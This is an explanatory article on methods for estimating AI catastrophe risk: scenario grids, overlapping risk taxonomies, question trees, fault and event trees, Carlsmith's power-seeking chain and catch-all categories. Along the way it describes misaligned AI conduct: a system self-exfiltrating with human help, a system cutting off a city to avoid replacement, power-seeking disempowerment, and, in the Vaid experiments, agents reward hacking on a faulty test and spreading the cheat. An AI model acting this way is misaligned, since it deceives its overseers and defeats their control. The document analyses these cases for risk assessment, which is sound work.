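Nobody can read through 15 million cells, so the consistency check works on pairs of conditions. The 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across different dimensions, and each impossible pair eliminates many cells. If an analyst decides that a slow transition (one of four speeds) cannot go with advanced AI arriving within 20 years (one of three timelines), that removes a twelfth of the grid, or 1,259,712 cells.

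Kilian and colleagues did not assign a probability to each remaining cell. They asked experts and other people interested in AI risk to rate every condition, and collected 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and had an algorithm sort the pairs into four clusters with similar scores. From these they wrote four futures:

- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive.
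- *Accelerating Change*: technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many simpler systems communicating with one another.
- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a sudden leap in AI abilities in a non-Western state.

Kilian and colleagues go too far in saying that their four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". The user of a clustering algorithm chooses how many clusters it produces, and each scenario describes one particular combination of conditions. The four are useful for planning, but they leave out nearly all of the grid.

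The likelihood ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected are not probabilities. Respondents rated artificial general intelligence at 0.51 and a competitive transition at 0.55, and averaging the two gave 0.53 for the combination. But a combination cannot be more probable than its less likely part, so its probability is at most 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. Similarly, advanced AI can first arrive in only one of the three time periods, yet the average ratings were 42% for under 20 years, 66% for 20 to 40 and 43% for over 40, which add up to 151%. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to judge each condition independently, and they acknowledge that the dimensions are "not all mutually exclusive". The ratings can indicate which conditions worry people most, but an analyst could not use them to assign probabilities to a set of non-overlapping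 outcomes.

### Modelling a sample of the cells

A grid can also be used to sample scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this for cyberattacks, using three dimensions: the attacker, the target and the method of attack. The attackers come from the research organisation RAND's five-step scale, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are critical infrastructure sectors listed by American and British agencies, and the methods come from a dataset of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Together, the three dimensions give 560 combinations.

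Building 560 detailed models would waste effort. Hobbyists, for example, will rarely attack well-guarded defence sites, so the methodology leaves that combination out. The choice among the rest depends partly on how AI helps the attacker. AI may make an attacker more skilled, allow many more attacks, or enable attacks that nobody could carry out before. A good sample includes scenarios of all three kinds, since a sample based only on past incidents would miss the third.

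Adding the probabilities of the sampled scenarios doesn't give the risk of the whole grid. Suppose one model covers criminals who lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, and its estimated probability of a disaster is 0.001. The model stands for 20 similar combinations, each with that same probability. The probability of at least one disaster is 0.001 if the disasters always occur together and 0.02 if no two ever do. An analyst who enters only 0.001 for all 20 is assuming the lowest possible figure.

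The range is wide because each cell holds a type of attack, and one future can contain attacks from many cells. A grid of attacks is a good way to choose what to study, but to divide futures into groups that don't overlap, the analyst also needs a rule, such as placing each future in the cell of its most damaging attack.

### Categories that overlap

In many familiar divisions of AI risk, a real event can fit more than one category. Analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes people's incentives and how incentives lead people to take risks with AI.

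Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

The crash was an accident with structural causes, so it belongs under both headings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as an additional way of looking at the same events, which allows for this overlap, but it causes problems when people treat structure as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, points out that if any risk can have structural causes, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Kilian and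 colleagues treated misuse, system failure and structural risk as alternatives in the part of their survey on the "dominant risk". The average likelihood ratings were 62%, 74% and 61%, which add up to 197%.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They group risks by the safeguards that would help and state that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In one of their examples, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's control. They would respond with safeguards against both misuse and misalignment. Putting the case in two areas is sensible for choosing safeguards, but adding up the areas' probabilities would count it twice.

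Their definition of a structural risk is nevertheless close to what a partition needs. It covers only harms that would still have happened if any one person had acted differently, or if any one AI system had been better aligned or safeguarded. The Uber crash doesn't qualify, because leaving one car's emergency brake switched on would have prevented it.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act on their own, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful, and what follows may look the same as if the system had decided to do it unprompted. The talk suggests the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. The proposal is persuasive for safeguards that work in both cases, such as monitoring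 what users and AI systems do, but less so for forecasting, because evidence about how many terrorists want to kill a million people is little help in predicting what aims AI systems will have.

Technical causes can overlap too. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe by their technical cause. In *specification gaming*, faulty training feedback rewards behaviour that a competent, well-meaning system would avoid. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system behaves well in training but competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. One system can suffer from both, and five of the accounts substantially involved both. The boundary also depends on how the two causes are defined. The researchers noted that under their definitions, a single piece of bad feedback among a huge number would make a failure count as specification gaming, even if that feedback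 had made no difference. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* puts a scenario by Cohen closer to goal misgeneralisation, whereas DeepMind filed it under specification gaming.

The same danger can also appear more than once in a catalogue. The MIT catalogue described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has entries for both broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", and subcategories, such as leaks of sensitive information. Anyone who added the probabilities of those two entries would count the leaks twice.

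The team then sorted the entries in two ways. The *domain taxonomy* groups them by kind of harm into seven domains with subdomains. Some subdomains overlap. For example, a campaign of AI-written lies before an election could belong under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" or under "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality".

The *causal taxonomy* is a grid with three dimensions: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each dimension also has an "other" value, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells, and each entry that the team could classify goes into exactly one. In the first dimension, "other" holds 21% of the classified entries. Some of these risks arise from people and AI systems interacting, while for others the source framework left the cause unclear.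 An analyst building a scenario set should separate the two, because interactions can have their own cell, while unknown causes belong in the catch-all.

### Deciding where a mixed case belongs

An analyst can fix overlapping categories by adding a rule for mixed cases, but the choice of rule affects the numbers. In the earlier power cut example, criminals alone caused a long power cut in 25 of 1,000 futures, a malfunctioning AI system alone did in 15, and both contributed in five. If the analyst counts the mixed cases as crime, the totals are 30 for crime and 15 for malfunction; counting them as malfunction changes the totals to 25 and 20.

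| Rule | Criminals | Malfunction | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaking order with criminals first | 30 | 15 | – | 45 |
| Tie-breaking order with malfunction first | 25 | 20 | – | 45 |
| A separate "both" cell | 25 | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| First-event rule, if criminals acted first in three of the five | 28 | 17 | – | 45 |

Every rule gives the correct total. But for the same futures, the criminals look twice as dangerous as the malfunction under one rule and only 25% more dangerous under another. Anyone who publishes a ranking of causes should therefore also publish the rule behind it.

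A *tie-breaking order* puts an outcome with several causes under whichever cause ranks highest on a fixed list. Rob Bensinger suggested one in a discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Suppose someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI system but fails to make the system do what they want. Bensinger would class the resulting disaster as an accident, because the person's goals make no difference if the system doesn't carry them out. A question tree has a tie-breaking order built in, since the first question that applies to an outcome determines its category.

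A *"both" cell* keeps the most information. It is the best choice when a mixture of causes might need its own safeguards, a possibility that Shah and colleagues leave to future work. However, the number of possible mixtures grows quickly, from one with two causes to 1,013 with ten.

A *first-event rule* classifies a future by the cause that occurred first. It works well when there are timestamped records, as there often are for a computer intrusion. But most chains of causes have no obvious beginning. The Uber crash could be said to have begun with the car failing to brake, with the engineers switching off the brake, or with the pressure on them to impress their chief executive. The analyst has to list in advance which events count, or each judge will decide differently how far back to go.

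### The ministry's tree

The ministry's analyst builds a tree from four questions:

1. Did a million-death event, as the ministry's question defines it, happen before the deadline? If not, the future falls under *no such event*.
2. Did people use AI with the intention of causing mass harm, and was this use necessary for the deaths? If so, it is *deliberate use*.
3. If not, was an AI system acting against its operators' intent necessary for the deaths? If so, it is *loss of control*.
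4. If not, did one AI system malfunction and so cause the deaths? If so, it is *malfunction*. Everything else goes into the *catch-all*.

The analyst's starting probabilities are invented, like the 1.6% that illustrated averaging over conditions earlier, and they replace that figure from here on:

| Category | Probability | Share of the million-death events |
|---|---|---|
| No such event | 0.950 | – |
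| Deliberate use | 0.020 | 40% |
| Loss of control | 0.015 | 30% |
| Malfunction | 0.005 | 10% |
| Catch-all | 0.010 | 20% |
| Total | 1.000 | 100% |

Each number is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The chance of an event is 0.05. Given an event, the chance that it was not deliberate use is 0.6. Given that, the chance that it was not loss of control is 0.5, and the chance that one of the remaining events was a malfunction is one third:

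P(malfunction) = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 0.005

The 0.01 in the catch-all is only a placeholder until the analyst has a better way to estimate it.

The questions need definitions that the ministry's panel can apply. "Intention" is the hardest. In the comments on his post, Krueger asked whether intending a result means seeking it or merely being able to predict it, and argued that a known side effect is not an accident. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a scale from law that separates the possibilities:

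- *intent*, where someone seeks the result;
- *oblique intent*, where it is a known side effect;
- *recklessness*, where someone knows there is a chance of it;
- *negligence*, where someone should have known;
- *accident*, where nobody could have expected them to know.

The ministry counts the first two as intention and defines mass harm as at least 1,000 deaths. A group that hoped to kill 5,000 people and killed two million therefore falls under deliberate use, but extortionists who shut down a water supply, expecting a quick payment and no deaths, do not.

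"Against its operators' intent" needs a narrow meaning, because every malfunction is something the operators did not want. The analyst adapts Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes, which depends on whether the system knew it was causing harm its developers did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an AI system running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If a system running the grid cut off a city to stop its operators from replacing it, that would count as loss of control. Systems with harmful habits from training fall between these two cases. Shah and colleagues count them as misaligned by using a very broad sense of "know". The ministry does the same, so that the panel won't have to decide whether a system had something like a conscious plan.

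"One system" includes all copies of the same model, so if a model gives the same fatal advice in 10,000 hospitals, the case counts as a malfunction. If thousands of different systems each do their own job correctly but interact disastrously, as in the flash crash, the case goes into the catch-all.

Before asking anyone for probabilities, the analyst tests the tree on cases that seem to fit more than one outcome. Suppose a misaligned AI system recruits terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, and gives them a weapon. This case falls under deliberate use, because the question about deliberate use comes first in the tree. If the system instead hires thieves who think they are stealing industrial secrets, the case falls under loss of control.

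A war between nuclear powers is harder to classify. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might help a country find its rival's hidden missiles. The rival might then fear losing them and strike first in a crisis, perhaps without using any AI in the fighting. In that case, the people who launched the missiles would have intended mass harm, but they would not have used AI to cause it, and no AI system would have disobeyed or malfunctioned, so the war goes into the catch-all. If the second question had been "Did people intend mass harm?", the war would have counted as deliberate use, alongside terrorists who get help from a chatbot. The ministry would then have had one probability for two dangers it would address very differently.

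The order of the questions also affects the numbers. Suppose that a fifth of the deliberate-use probability, 0.004, comes from cases in which the deaths also required an AI system to act against its operators' intent. If the analyst asked about loss of control first, those cases would be counted there instead. Deliberate use would drop from 0.020 to 0.016, loss of control would rise from 0.015 to 0.019, and the ministry would see a different danger at the top of the list. The analyst keeps the original order but records the 0.004 separately, because improving control over AI systems might prevent those events as well.

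A grid makes such mixtures visible. The last three questions each ask about one property, so they divide the futures with a million deaths into eight cells. Deliberate use takes up four of the cells, since it includes every case where people used AI to cause mass harm, whatever else went wrong. Loss of control takes up two, malfunction one and the catch-all one. The analyst can use the grid to look for mixed cases and the tree to ask for probabilities for four categories instead of eight.

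Neither version yet matches the ministry's spending options. Terrorists might use AI to start an epidemic or to destroy a power grid, and both would count as deliberate use. The analyst can divide each of the four categories by means of death (disease, failed infrastructure or anything else), which gives 12 cells, and file each event under whichever means killed the most people. Tracing the chains of causes within each category will show which cells need their own estimates.

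An analyst can also add detail to one part of a tree without changing the rest. If the ministry's officials want a separate item for a country run by machines, the analyst could add a question under "no such event", which would split the 0.95 and leave the other four probabilities unchanged. Adding the same question to a grid as a new property would double the number of cells.

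## Tracing the causes that lead to each outcome

The ministry's analyst gave loss of control a probability of 0.015 without explaining how it would happen. To check that number, the analyst needs to trace the pathways to that outcome, identifying what would have to happen before an AI system acting against its operators' intent could kill a million people, how likely each event is, and where someone could interrupt the sequence. The pathways may overlap, and the outcomes will still be mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

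### Working backward and forward

A *fault tree* starts from one harm, the *top event*, and works backward to its causes. American aerospace and missile engineers were using fault trees by the mid-1960s, before the Reactor Safety Study. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a guide for NASA, tell analysts to look at each step for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above. A gate then joins those causes:

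| Gate | The event above occurs if | Probability with two causes | If the causes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both causes occur | P(A) × P(B given A) | P(A) × P(B) |
| OR | At least one cause occurs | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) |

Engineers call the smallest combinations of bottom-level causes that produce the top event *minimal cut sets*. Each one is a pathway.

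An *event tree* works forward from a first event, with a branch for each thing that could happen next, until every branch ends in an outcome. Suppose a fire starts in a factory. The sprinklers work or fail, and if they fail, the fire brigade arrives in time or too late. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on everything earlier in the branch. The brigade's probability, for example, is its chance of arriving in time given that the sprinklers have failed. Like the ministry's tree of questions, an event tree is a partition, but only of the futures in which its first event happens.

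Engineers often use an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree to estimate the probability of one step, such as the failure of the sprinklers. Stamatelatos and colleagues extend the fault tree down to the level where failure data exist, or further if the connections between systems only appear at a lower level.

### A small tree for loss of control

The analyst's fault tree for the running example joins three conditions with an AND gate. All the numbers are illustrative.

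| Event | How the analyst gets the number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Top event:** an AI system acting against its operators' intent causes a million deaths | A and B and C | 0.019 |
| **A.** A system acts against its operators' intent in a way that could kill a million people | A1 or A2 | 0.10 |
| A1. Its training gave it a harmful aim | Estimate | 0.07 |
| A2. Other AI systems draw it into harmful behaviour | Estimate | 0.04 |
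| **B.** Nobody stops it in time, given A | B1 or B2 | 0.38 |
| B1. Nobody notices | Estimate | 0.20 |
| B2. Somebody notices but can't stop it | Estimate | 0.18 |
| **C.** At least a million people die, given A and B | Estimate | 0.50 |

The analyst estimates a 0.01 probability that a harmful aim and the influence of other systems are both at work, so A is 0.07 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.10. Noticing and failing to notice are mutually exclusive, so B is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. The probability of the top event is then 0.10 × 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.019.

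That is higher than the 0.015 in the partition because the tree also includes events in which people deliberately used AI to cause mass harm. The analyst had already estimated these at 0.004 and counted them under deliberate use. Subtracting that 0.004 leaves 0.015. These invented numbers match by design, but real estimates seldom would, and the analyst would then have to find out which one was wrong.

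The tree has four minimal cut sets, since either cause under A can combine with either cause under B. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that engineers typically add the probabilities of the cut sets, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small and the cut sets rarely overlap. Here the sum would be 0.11 × 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.0209, which is 10% too high.

The tree can also show what a safeguard would achieve. Suppose better monitoring halves the chance that nobody notices, from 0.20 to 0.10. B falls by less than 0.10, because people would be unable to stop some of the additional systems they notice. In the original tree, people who notice a system fail to stop it 22.5% of the time (0.18 / 0.80). If that rate stays the same, B becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.225 ≈ 0.30, and the probability of the top event falls from 0.019 to about 0.015.

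### When nobody knows which gate is right

An analyst can list the right causes and still join them wrongly. The problem is easy to see in a fault tree that Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, built for an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

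- such a runaway improvement is possible;
- people create a "seed AI" that can begin it;
- containment fails, so the resulting system gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Many of the lower branches include a catch-all. A seed AI, for example, may have a novel design, copy a whole human brain or be of some "other" type, which covers designs nobody has thought of. This solves a problem that Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge in ordinary fault trees, which include only the faults the analyst considers realistic. But these catch-alls can't widen the top event, so a catastrophe caused by an AI system that never improved itself would fall outside this tree.

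Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the gates, and marked these "AND/OR?". One such gate joins four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. If any one of the four would be enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If developers need all four, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others:

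AND: 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06  OR: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the tree its own probability. If the versions were equally likely, the average here would be 0.5, but reporting only that average would hide that the whole disagreement is about how the measures work together.

They make the same kind of slip when describing containment. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restate this with *and*. Only "and" fits their definition, since either barrier alone would keep the system from dominating the world. If each barrier independently had a 10% chance of failing, the probability that containment fails would be 1% with "and" but 19% with "or".

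### Why a chain is not a partition

The best-known chain of probabilities about AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

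His argument is a fault tree with one AND gate and six inputs. The table gives his probability for each step and the chance, calculated from his probabilities, that the chain stops there. The last column shows what could still go wrong if it does.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance that the chain stops here | What the "no" branch may still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% | Terrorists use a less capable system to design a disease |
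| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% | Scientists build one out of curiosity and it seizes power |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% | A dictator takes over with the help of an obedient system |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 7.3% | A system with no interest in power causes a disaster by mistake |
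| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8.1% | AI systems kill millions before people regain control |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% | People have lost control for good, but the future has still gone fairly well |
| All six steps occur | – | 5.1% | – |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He had always treated the 5% as rough, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also invited readers to replace his 65% for the first step, which now looks low because AI has advanced so quickly since 2021. Setting that step to 100% and keeping the others the same would raise the total to 7.9%.

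Carlsmith calls estimates based on these steps "lower bounds", even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, a developer might accidentally deploy an unsafe system that never looked attractive to deploy. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition doesn't cover catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which a misaligned system causes damage without seeking power.

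A reader who takes the 5% as the total risk from AI is therefore treating every "no" as safe, which can be misleading. At the fifth step, Carlsmith's numbers imply an 8.1% probability that AI systems do over $1 trillion in damage without disempowering humanity, which is higher than the probability of the catastrophe at the end of the chain. He cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so damage on this scale could well come with more than a million deaths. The ministry would count such an outcome as loss of control if it happened before 2036.

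*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a concern, shared by the AI researcher Nate Soares, that Carlsmith breaks the risk into events that must all happen, when it may be more natural to list several ways for things to go wrong. (The review also argues that the framing biases people towards low estimates, which is a separate, psychological problem.) The objection is right about the total risk, which needs an OR gate above the chain to include other pathways. But multiplying probabilities is still correct within one pathway, and as Carlsmith points out, an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to happen.

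He also tried a three-step version, which multiplies out to 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%. This version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every future in the six-step chain and some others, and its probability should be at least the six-step chain's 5.1%. The gap is too small to matter among estimates this rough, but comparing a long and a short version is a quick test of consistency.

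### Following every "no" to an outcome

To turn a chain into a partition, the analyst continues past each "no" with the remaining questions until every branch reaches a named outcome. In the ministry's case, this produces an event tree that includes the futures where no system ever acts dangerously against its operators' intent. The table divides 1,000 illustrative futures:

| Where the chain ends | Futures | No such event | Deliberate use | Loss of control | Malfunction | Catch-all |
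|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system acts dangerously against its operators' intent | 900 | 877 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| One does, but people stop it | 62 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody stops it, but it causes fewer than a million deaths | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody stops it, and it causes a million deaths | 19 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The chain reaches its last step in 19 futures, but a million-death event happens in 50. The other 31 are in rows where the chain ended with a "no", because such an event can also have causes outside the chain. For example, terrorists could use an AI system in June even if someone had stopped a different, disobedient one in March.

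The row where nobody stops the system but fewer than a million people die also needs attention. Most of its futures count as "no such event", but they may include an outcome the ministry's officials wanted to list separately, in which machines run the country. Ending the chain at this row would hide that outcome.

The totals in the bottom row match the partition the analyst started with. If the deliberate-use column had added up to 35 instead of 20, the analyst would have to change either the original estimate or one of the branches.

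### Starting from the AI system

An analyst who works backward from a list of harms can find new causes of those harms, but not harms missing from the list. To find missing harms, the analyst can also start from the AI system and ask what it makes possible. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that traces pathways in both directions. Where a reactor assessment uses a list of parts, the framework uses a list of *aspects* of the AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). Assessors use this list to identify hazards and trace how each could lead to harm in society.

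Suppose an AI system knows a great deal about chemistry and can place orders with suppliers. An assessor who works forward from these two aspects might identify poisoned drinking water as a possible harm, even if the original list had only epidemics and power cuts. The assessor might then work backward from poisoned water and find another aspect that matters, such as access to a treatment plant's controls.

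An AI model has no separate parts whose failure rates engineers could combine in an ordinary fault tree. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the system may also fail in ways the tree doesn't include. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Conventional fault trees also tend to leave out errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing. These errors matter most for loss of control, because an AI system acting against its operators' intent is doing the wrong thing almost by definition. Stamatelatos and colleagues include errors of omission, such as a crew member failing to switch on a pump, but generally leave out errors of commission because the range of possible wrong actions is hard to limit.

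For risks with little historical data, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for probabilities and severities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them. This seems more honest than giving a precise number, although a band that runs from 0.1% to 1% can be too wide to show whether a risk is acceptable. The index of aspects makes the search for hazards more systematic, but the pathways can still overlap, so the ministry would have to sort the results into its partition before adding them up. It would also have to consider how different AI systems affect one another, because its question covers all of them.

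### Steps with a shared cause

Suppose an AI system can do serious harm only if two safeguards fail: a program that monitors it and a team that reviews its orders for laboratory equipment. Each safeguard fails in 14% of futures. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 2% of futures (0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196).

Now suppose that in 200 of those futures, a race with competitors leads the company to neglect both safeguards, and each then fails half the time. In the other 800, each fails 5% of the time. Within each group, the two safeguards fail independently of each other.

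| Conditions | Futures | Monitor fails | Reviewers fail | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| No race | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 140 | 52 |

Both safeguards fail in 52 futures, more than two and a half times the first estimate. The 14% for each safeguard was correct, but the analyst needed the chance that the reviewers fail *given that the monitor has failed*. That chance is 52 out of 140, or about 37%, and 0.14 × 0.37 gives the right answer of 0.052.

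The same race makes it *less* likely that at least one safeguard fails, because the failures tend to occur in the same futures. The probability is 0.14 + 0.14 − 0.052 = 0.228, compared with 0.260 if the failures were independent. Ignoring a shared cause of this kind therefore makes the estimated probability too low for an AND gate and too high for an OR gate.

With more backups, the error can be much larger. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail independently is one in a billion. But if just 1% of failures come from something that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw, the chance of losing them all is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. They address this by adding the shared cause to the tree as a separate input, so that the tree accounts for the components failing either independently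 or all at once.

Carlsmith tries to account for dependence between the steps by making each one conditional on the earlier ones. He gives the fourth step 65%, partly because high-impact failures become much more likely once there are strong incentives to build powerful systems and safe ones are much harder to build. He also expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alarm people early enough to respond, which lower the probability. A correct conditional estimate has to include both effects, and Carlsmith admits that this is difficult because people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened.

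### Failures that spread between AI agents

A failure in one system can also cause a failure in the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to test whether cheating spreads this way among AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code aimed at passing that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test.

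Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%. If one GPT-4.1 agent works with no cheat in view and a second then sees the result, the chance that both cheat is 0.09 × 0.86, or 7.7%. That is almost ten times the 0.8% obtained by treating the two agents as independent and multiplying 9% by itself.

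The experiments also showed that a shared cause could make many agents cheat before any of them had influenced another. In the first round, when the team record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told the agents that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

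Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. An event tree would therefore need further branches after "the reviewer catches it" instead of treating that as a safe outcome.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours and no label showed whether a program had been accepted. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share on the first problem to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

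The strength of the link varies with both the task and the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that separate agents' failures can be linked, but they don't show how often such links would form in other kinds of work, or whether agents would copy something far more harmful.

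The ministry's analyst therefore can't get the 0.04 for "other AI systems draw it into harmful behaviour" from these experiments or from tests of single agents, which would miss this kind of failure. Vaid recommends testing models while they can see other agents' graded work. If an AI monitor reads the same shared records as the agents it watches, the analyst should also ask for a test of the whole group and use the rate at which the agents and the monitor fail together.

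## Defining the catch-all category and estimating its probability

The ministry's analyst has traced pathways for loss of control and could do the same for the other named categories, but the catch-all's probability of 0.010 is still a placeholder. A fault tree can't provide a better estimate, because the analyst can't trace the causes of a disaster nobody has thought of. Setting the probability to zero would be worse, since that would treat the list of causes as complete.

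### What belongs in "other"

A catch-all mixes things the analyst knows about with things nobody knows about. It holds named possibilities that seemed too unlikely to need their own category, mixtures of causes that fit no heading, and possibilities that nobody has conceived. With invented probabilities, the ministry's catch-all might break down like this:

| Part of the catch-all | Example | Probability |
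|---|---|---|
| Named but minor | AI finds a country's hidden missiles, and the country launches them for fear of losing them | 0.002 |
| Named but minor | Many AI systems work correctly on their own but interact disastrously | 0.001 |
| Named but minor | Extortionists use AI to shut down a water supply, expecting no deaths | 0.001 |
| Mixture that fits no heading | Two different AI systems malfunction at once, and neither failure alone would have killed a million people | 0.001 |
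| Not yet conceived | – | 0.005 |
| Total | | 0.010 |

The catch-all category is only for events that would fit none of the named categories. A disaster nobody imagined can still fit one of them. For example, if an AI system defied its operators and killed a million people by an unforeseen method, the event would count as loss of control.

Recording the parts separately shows how much of the catch-all probability is a guess about the unknown. The analyst can estimate the first four rows from evidence, as with the main categories. The ministry can also prepare for them, for example by paying water companies to keep hand-operated valves. If the missile scenario began to look more likely, the analyst could give it its own category without changing the rest.

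Recording minor items also lets the analyst check that they are minor in total. Thirty discarded items with a probability of 0.0005 each would add up to 0.015, as much as the probability of loss of control. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), an outside review of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, discusses this problem. It distinguishes two ways the study could be incomplete. The study team might have failed to identify every significant accident sequence, or it might have stopped calculating too soon. The team maintained that the known sequences it had dropped added up to very little. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this, but they had not checked it.

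A danger can also be missing from the analyst's list but known to others. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, illustrates this in slides about Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth who flew on home-made wings. The slides divide the dangers into those Daedalus identified, those he missed but modern hang-glider pilots know about, and those still unidentified. The ministry's analyst should therefore consult outside specialists before labelling anything "not yet conceived".

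### Category N + 1

Kaplan and Garrick agreed with their critic that the Reactor Safety Study was bound to be incomplete, but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argued that whatever people build instead will also need a risk analysis, which will also be incomplete, so incompleteness can't be a reason to choose one option over another.

That reply goes too far, because the gap can be larger for one option than the other. A ministry deciding whether to let an AI system run the power grid has decades of records of human operators' mistakes and almost none of the AI system's.

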